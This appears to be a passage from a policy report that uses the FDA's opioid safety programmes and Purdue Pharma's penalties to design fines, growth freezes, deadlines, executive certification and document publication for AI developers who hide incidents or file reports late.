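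*Whose Risks Count* (2026) offers a partial model for this kind of check. It compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to investors in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The test is lenient, because a filing passes if it mentions the right type of risk, even if it describes nothing like the incident. The study also leaves out companies that did not file with the commission, including OpenAI, which the researchers linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. The researchers found incidents through media coverage, so that ranking partly reflects how famous each company is.

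For a stricter comparison, a regulator could require developers to file every safety claim in their advertising, along with the evidence for it. One team would then check the claims against the product's harm rates. Suppose a company advertises a homework assistant as safe for children, but children report harm from it three times as often per conversation as adults do. The company would have to explain the difference or drop the claim.

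Filed advertisements would not include what salespeople say or show in private, such as the misleading graphs that some Purdue representatives used with doctors. Business customers could report misleading sales claims through the same outside channel they use for faults. Many would have reason to, because they may be liable when a product they bought on a false promise harms someone.

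## Penalties and enforcement that would change a developer's conduct

A regulator with good evidence of a breach still needs a penalty it is willing to use. The FDA had two sanctions for companies that violated a REMS, and it used neither for the opioid programs. Purdue later received criminal penalties of more than $5 billion under other laws, but the Justice Department is collecting only about 4 percent of that. Penalties for AI developers would work better if they came sooner, started small and were easy to collect.

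### The FDA's two sanctions

If a manufacturer fails to comply with its REMS, the FDA can declare the drug misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship across state lines. For a drug sold nationally, that amounts to taking it off the market.

The agency can also fine the company. eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table* gives the current limits, which HHS (2026) adjusts for inflation every year. The maximum is $377,701 for one violation and $1,510,803 for all violations in a single proceeding. If a violation continues after a written notice, the company can owe $377,701 for the first 30 days. The amount then doubles every 30 days until it reaches $1,510,803 per period, and the total cannot exceed $15,108,023.

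A company that ignored the FDA's notice would reach that total in about a year, and delay beyond that point would not increase its penalty in the same proceeding.

The FDA rarely used these powers. By 2013, when the Inspector General's first review of the programs came out, the agency had never fined a company over a REMS or withdrawn a drug because of one, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *The agency is not receiving timely reports from industry sponsors*.

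The FDA had no legal basis for either sanction in the opioid programs, because as of September 2019 it had not found a violation. The design of the programs made violations hard to find. The training was voluntary, so a missed target did not show that any company had broken a rule. With 33 manufacturers sharing one program, it would also have been hard to tell which was at fault.

Even for a clear violation, declaring a long-acting opioid misbranded would have been drastic, because patients who had taken the drug for years could have abruptly lost their supply, and some might have turned to street drugs. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that both sanctions were "not necessarily practical for simple violations" and could reduce access for patients with appropriate prescriptions. So a manufacturer that submits a report a month late can be fairly confident that the FDA will not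 take its drug off the market.

In 2018, the SUPPORT Act gave the FDA another strong power, the authority to order recalls of controlled substances in some circumstances. The FDA wrote in its requests to Congress for fiscal 2025 that the great majority of companies recall a drug when asked. But a recall also removes the product from the market, so it is no better as a response to a late or incomplete report.

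### The recommendation for quicker fines

In 2020 the Inspector General's office recommended that the FDA seek "more streamlined authority" to fine companies that violate a REMS. It gave the example of a manufacturer that makes no good-faith effort to hand over data it could easily provide. The FDA neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, but said it would set up a working group to study possible legislation.

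The HHS Office of Inspector General now lists that recommendation as implemented and closed on March 31, 2025. On the same day, it closed its 2013 recommendation that the FDA seek power to enforce its assessment plans. Both recommendations only asked the FDA to seek new powers, so closing them does not mean Congress granted any. The office's public listings don't describe what the FDA did.

There is little sign of a new power since then. The FDA's requests to Congress for fiscal 2026 include nothing on REMS fines. *FDA's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget is Chock-Full of Legislative Proposals* (Karst, 2026) lists the titles of the next year's 27 requests, none of which mentions REMS. The limits on fines in force in August 2026 were still the original ones, adjusted for inflation.

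One of the 27 requests would let the FDA fine companies that don't report where their active ingredients come from, and take their products off the market. So the agency seems to think fines for missing reports can work, at least in that area.

### What Purdue paid

In the 2007 case, Purdue's affiliate and three executives agreed to pay $634.5 million. GAO had reported that OxyContin sales passed $1 billion a year by 2001, so the penalty equaled less than eight months of sales at that rate. Purdue committed more crimes after the penalty, though it might have behaved even worse without it.

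The second case involved much larger sums. The table shows how Purdue's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice treated each part.

| Part of the settlement | Amount | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $3.544 billion | An ordinary claim in Purdue's bankruptcy |
| Criminal forfeiture | $2 billion | $225 million in cash, with credit for up to $1.775 billion that states, tribes and local governments receive |
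| Civil settlement | $2.8 billion | A further claim in the bankruptcy |

Madeline Cox Arleo, a federal judge in New Jersey, accepted Purdue Pharma's plea and sentenced the company on April 28, 2026, more than five years after it pleaded guilty. Appeals over legal protection for the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, had prolonged the bankruptcy and delayed the sentencing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Purdue Pharma’s $5.5 Billion Criminal Plea Deal Approved by Judge* (2026). The fine and forfeiture total $5.544 billion, of which the Justice Department collects $225 million.

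A forfeiture takes away the proceeds of a crime. The plea agreement put Purdue's $2 billion forfeiture ahead of every other claim on the company's money, but the department agreed to accept $225 million in cash and credit up to $1.775 billion of Purdue's settlements with states, tribes and local governments towards the rest. The credit applied only if a company with a public mission replaced Purdue. Otherwise the department could have claimed the full $2 billion before anyone else was paid.

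The fine had no such priority. It was a general unsecured claim, so the government had to share whatever remained with Purdue's other ordinary creditors. Insurance Journal's *Purdue Pharma Receives $5.5B Sentence, Paving Way for Opioid Settlement* (2026) reported that most of the $5.5 billion will therefore go unpaid.

There was a good reason for this leniency. A bigger fine on a bankrupt company mostly takes money from its victims, so a larger payment to the Justice Department would have left less for everyone else. The bankruptcy plan provides $7.4 billion, including at least $6.5 billion from the Sacklers. Most of it goes to state and local governments, and $865 million goes to injured people, some of whom may receive nothing because they can't find their old prescription records. LaBelle (2026), an addiction policy expert at Georgetown University, pointed out that the federal $225 million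 could go into the general Treasury instead of treatment.

Judge Arleo said she could not jail Purdue's executives or owners because the Justice Department had charged only the company in the 2020 case. The plea agreement preserved the department's right to charge individuals and required Purdue to disclose what it knew about those involved. Ed Bisch, whose son died of an overdose in 2001, told the court that punishment by a fine means "legal for a price". Arleo said she hoped prosecutors would handle future cases differently, so that companies don't treat fines as "the cost of doing business".

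Purdue was to close within days of the sentencing. Its replacement is Knoa Pharma, according to the Washington Examiner's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve after judge approves sentence* (2026). Mulvihill (2026), in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*, describes it as focused on the public good. Knoa is a nonprofit that will make addiction treatments and drugs that reverse overdoses.

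Losing the whole company is a heavier punishment than a $225 million penalty. But the loss came nine years after the conspiracies ended, so it gave an executive in 2010 little reason to act differently.

### When evasion pays

A company that cares only about money gains from evading a duty when:

G > p × F

Here G is what the company gains by evading, p is the chance of punishment, and F is the sum it actually pays. In the plea agreement, Purdue and the government estimated the loss from the offences and the value of the property subject to forfeiture at $2 billion each. That is a rough figure for G, though Purdue's profit would have been smaller.

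If a company in Purdue's position expected to pay the full $5.544 billion, evasion would be profitable only if the chance of punishment were below about 36 percent. If it expected to pay only $225 million, evasion would be profitable even if punishment were certain. If it expected to pay the whole $2 billion forfeiture, including the credited part, it would break even if punishment were certain and profit if it had any chance of escape. A penalty that only takes back the gain is therefore not enough to deter a company that might escape punishment.

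Delay weakens the penalty further. A company that can earn 10 percent a year on its money needs to set aside only about 24 cents today for each dollar it must pay in 15 years. At that rate, when the company decided whether to evade, the full $5.544 billion would be worth about $1.3 billion, less than the gain.

The same calculation shows how weak some AI penalties are. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue might gain $50 million by hiding an incident until after an important product launch. The table compares the maximum penalties for a single violation and includes the FDA's limit for a continuing REMS violation as a reference.

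| Law | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in the developer's revenue | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | 26 minutes | No chance is high enough |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 79 minutes | No chance is high enough |
| FDA, continuing REMS violation | $15.1 million | Under 7 hours | No chance is high enough |
| European Union, AI Act | $600 million (3 percent of turnover) | 11 days | Above 8 percent |

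California would have to prove more than 50 separate violations before its penalties exceeded the developer's gain. The European figure is a maximum. If the actual fine were a tenth of that, the chance of punishment would have to be above 83 percent for the expected fine to exceed the gain.

Developers have other reasons to comply. Customers might leave, injured people might sue, and many employees would refuse to hide an incident. The formula also treats a company as one person, although the manager who decides to conceal something may have moved to another job before the company pays a penalty. The formula is most useful for showing a regulator's options, which are to make punishment more likely, make the penalty larger or earlier, or stop the company from gaining while the breach continues.

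### Fines that start automatically

The simplest way to make punishment more likely is to make it automatic. For example, a daily fine could start the morning after a developer misses the deadline for a scheduled report, without an official having to open a case.

Drug law already has a penalty similar to a fine that applies automatically when a deadline passes. A company that doesn't submit required information about a clinical trial can owe up to $15,107, and the same again for every day it leaves the violation uncorrected more than 30 days after the FDA notifies it. But the FDA still has to send that notice and pursue the case.

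For example, the fine for a late report could be 1 percent of the product's average daily revenue for each day of delay, with the rate doubling every 30 days. For a product that earns $10 million a day, a report three days late would cost $300,000. A developer that stalled for 180 days would owe about $189 million.

The formula for a penalty has to be simple. In 2011 Congress authorised the FDA to charge food companies for repeat inspections after a safety failure. In its fiscal 2025 requests to Congress, the agency said it had never collected these fees, partly because the system was so complex to set up, and asked for a fixed fee instead.

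Automatic rules also penalize honest mistakes. A low starting rate keeps the fines for these small, and the law could allow one short extension if the developer asks before the deadline. The fine would not start if the regulator's website failed. A developer could appeal afterwards to recover its money, but it would have to send the report in the meantime.

A dishonest developer might meet a reporting deadline by sending an empty report. The FDA could not punish companies that left requested information out of their REMS assessments, but an AI law could list the required figures and treat a report as late until the developer has supplied all of them. Checking whether the figures are true would still take an audit.

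Fines for late incident reports are harder to calculate because the deadline usually depends on when the developer discovered the incident. A regulator could calculate the fine later, once it learns from internal records when staff first knew. This would give developers less reason to delay officially acknowledging an incident.

In the United States, such fines might also face a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties. FDLI's *Wulferic, LLC v. FDA* covers a dispute over the FDA's fines for unauthorised tobacco products. If developers won a similar right, a contested fine could take years to collect. But developers would have little to contest in many cases of late reporting, because the deadline and the date of arrival are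 both on record.

### Making reports cheaper than silence

If a developer expects a fine whenever it reports harm, it will look for reasons not to report. Reporting saves it money only when the penalty for reporting is lower than the penalty for silence multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

Suppose a developer pays a $2 million fine if it reports an incident, and a $20 million fine if it conceals the incident and is caught, which happens 5 percent of the time. Concealment then costs $1 million on average, so the developer saves money by hiding the incident. The regulator could make reporting less expensive than concealment by cutting the fine for reported incidents to $500,000 or by raising the chance of detection above 10 percent.

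The federal rules on free drug samples show one way to design penalties that would change a company's conduct. Drug companies give samples to doctors, and selling them is a crime. A company can owe up to $2.6 million for each conviction of one of its representatives after the second within ten years. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a conviction does not count towards that penalty if the company supplied the information that led to it. A company that fails to make a required report about samples can owe up to $262,614.

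An AI law could follow the same pattern. It would automatically fine developers only for late or missing reports, not for the number of harms they reported. A developer that reported an incident promptly would still have to fix the fault, and victims could still sue. Concealing an incident would carry a much larger penalty.

### Penalties that grow with the company

A fixed maximum penalty deters a company less as it grows. A maximum set as a percentage of revenue rises with the company's size, and officials can find the revenue figure in its accounts. But revenue is a poor measure of what a company gained from a particular breach. A new developer with a dangerous model may have few sales and therefore face only a small penalty, while a conglomerate could face an enormous one for a minor fault in one small product.

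American criminal law can instead set the maximum fine at twice the offender's gain or twice the victims' loss. In Purdue's case, the sentencing guidelines multiplied the $2 billion loss by 1.8 to 3.6, giving a range of $3.6 billion to $7.2 billion. The company's earlier conviction raised the multiplier, while its cooperation and acceptance of responsibility lowered it. The agreed fine was slightly below the bottom of that range.

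A penalty based on a share of the product's revenue would work for late reports, where speed matters most, because measuring the developer's gain requires a long investigation. For proven evasion, the penalty could be a multiple of the gain. To deter evasion, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of catching the evader, so if regulators catch one evader in four, it must be more than four times the gain.

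A multiple that large could bankrupt a developer, and the government would again compete with victims for the money. Frequent small fines reduce this danger because they arrive while the company can still pay. A regulator could also require the largest developers to keep a deposit for penalties and victims' claims, or to carry insurance. The insurance should cover only compensation to victims, because a company that can insure against fines has less reason to avoid them.

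### Limits on growth instead of withdrawal

Regulators are reluctant to use sanctions that remove a product people depend on. Purdue's plea agreement even protected its successor from such a sanction, by allowing Purdue to withdraw its guilty plea if the Inspector General's office tried to bar the successor from federal health programs.

Withdrawing a widely used AI model would also harm its users. A hospital might lose software that its staff rely on, and businesses would have to rebuild products at short notice. A regulator that knows this will hesitate to withdraw a model, and the developer can count on that.

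A freeze on growth would do less damage because existing customers could keep using the model. While in breach, the developer could not sign up new customers, add new uses or release a more capable successor. If a model earns $100 million a month and is growing by 10 percent a month, a three-month freeze would cost the developer about $64 million in lost revenue. The freeze would also reduce G in the deterrence condition, because the developer could not use the time it gained to win more customers.

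The DEA had a tool like this for opioids. The agency could in principle have held Purdue's manufacturing quota at the previous year's level until the company accounted for its suspect doctors. But it would first have needed better evidence, because Purdue had not disclosed how many prescriptions those doctors wrote.

A freeze would still have drawbacks. People who wanted to start using the model would have to wait, or might choose a less safe rival. The developer might rename the model or sell it through a partner, so the order would have to cover every product built on the model. Security repairs would have to continue. If the model were helping people build weapons or causing serious injuries, a freeze would be too weak, and the regulator would need the power to withdraw the model immediately.

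### Deadlines for the regulator

A freeze could last indefinitely if the regulator never finished its review, which is a real risk given the FDA's late replies on the long-acting opioid program. An AI law could end a freeze after 90 days unless the regulator gave a written reason to extend it. The law could also require the regulator to publish a list of overdue reviews.

Developers might then try to use up the regulator's 90 days by sending thousands of disorganised pages. To prevent this, the 90 days could begin only when the report was complete. The regulator could misuse that rule by repeatedly declaring reports incomplete, so it should have to list everything missing within two weeks of receiving a report.

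Binding deadlines put pressure on an agency. By law, the FDA has 180 days to approve a drug application or offer the company a hearing, and Vanda Pharmaceuticals sued in 2024 over the agency's use of different targets. One of the 27 requests Karst lists would replace the 180-day limit with targets the FDA negotiates with industry. But a deadline that companies can enforce in court can pull staff away from more dangerous cases, so public reporting may be a better remedy for most late reviews.

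A regulator needs enough staff to meet its deadlines. The National Law Review notes that vacancies and the layoffs of April 2025 have raised doubts about the FDA's capacity to inspect factories. An AI regulator would have to compete with developers for people who understand the models.

Automatic fines help because they take little staff time, leaving reviewers free to study the reports. Fees from developers could pay for more reviewers, but AI Now has criticised the leverage that company fees give industry over the FDA. A levy fixed by law would be safer than one the companies renegotiate every few years. The fines should go to the Treasury so that the regulator doesn't profit from imposing them.

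### Executives who certify reports

A fine on a company may not deter the person who makes the decision. An executive might earn a $2 million bonus for launching a model on time, then leave and keep the bonus even if the company later pays a $200 million penalty for what it concealed at launch.

A law could require a named senior executive to sign each safety report, certifying that they had read the internal monitoring results for every product, that the report included all the required figures, and that they knew of no serious harm missing from it. An executive who knowingly signed a false statement would be personally liable. The signed report would also give prosecutors a record of who was responsible and what that person claimed to know.

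Drug law already penalizes some false statements to the government. A company that knowingly submits a false certification about a clinical trial breaks the law, though the basic fine is only $15,107. For some other false statements about drugs, an individual can owe up to $556,526.

Personal liability for honest mistakes would make executives too cautious, and they might delay reports while lawyers checked every line. The penalty should so apply only to those who knew the report was false or ignored obvious warnings. The person who signs the report should also have authority over the model's release, because a company could otherwise choose a junior safety manager to take the blame.

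The 2007 case suggests that this measure may have only a limited effect, since Purdue committed further crimes after three of its executives pleaded guilty. But those pleas did not depend on what the executives knew. A charge of signing a false statement would have, so it might have frightened their successors more.

### Publishing the documents

Purdue's plea agreement requires a public online archive of documents about the crimes and the alleged civil violations. The archive covers documents that Purdue gave the Justice Department and that the department identifies as relevant, except privileged ones. Purdue can dispute whether a document belongs there, but the department decides. The agreement calls the archive "permanent" but requires Purdue and its successors to maintain it for only five years.

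An archive can show how a company evaded a duty, which a fine alone does not. Other regulators can look for the same methods, and victims can use the evidence in their own cases. The prospect of publication might deter executives who would not personally pay a fine. But Purdue's archive could open only once the bankruptcy plan took effect, years after the conspiracies ended in 2017. For AI, a court or regulator could order publication within a year of finding a serious breach, and a public library could keep the files so that access doesn't depend on the company.

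The main danger of publishing internal documents is that employees will stop writing down their concerns. Much of the evidence against Purdue came from emails and internal reviews, and a developer that expects publication might tell its staff to discuss problems by phone. Limiting publication to cases of proven evasion would reduce that danger. The law could also require developers to keep written records of decisions about safety and release. If those records were missing, a court could assume that they would have counted against the company.

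Some AI documents would be dangerous to publish, such as those with instructions for getting past a model's safeguards. The regulator could remove those instructions, along with users' private conversations, but it should not let the developer decide what to remove. Emails about why managers delayed a report would rarely contain such instructions or conversations.
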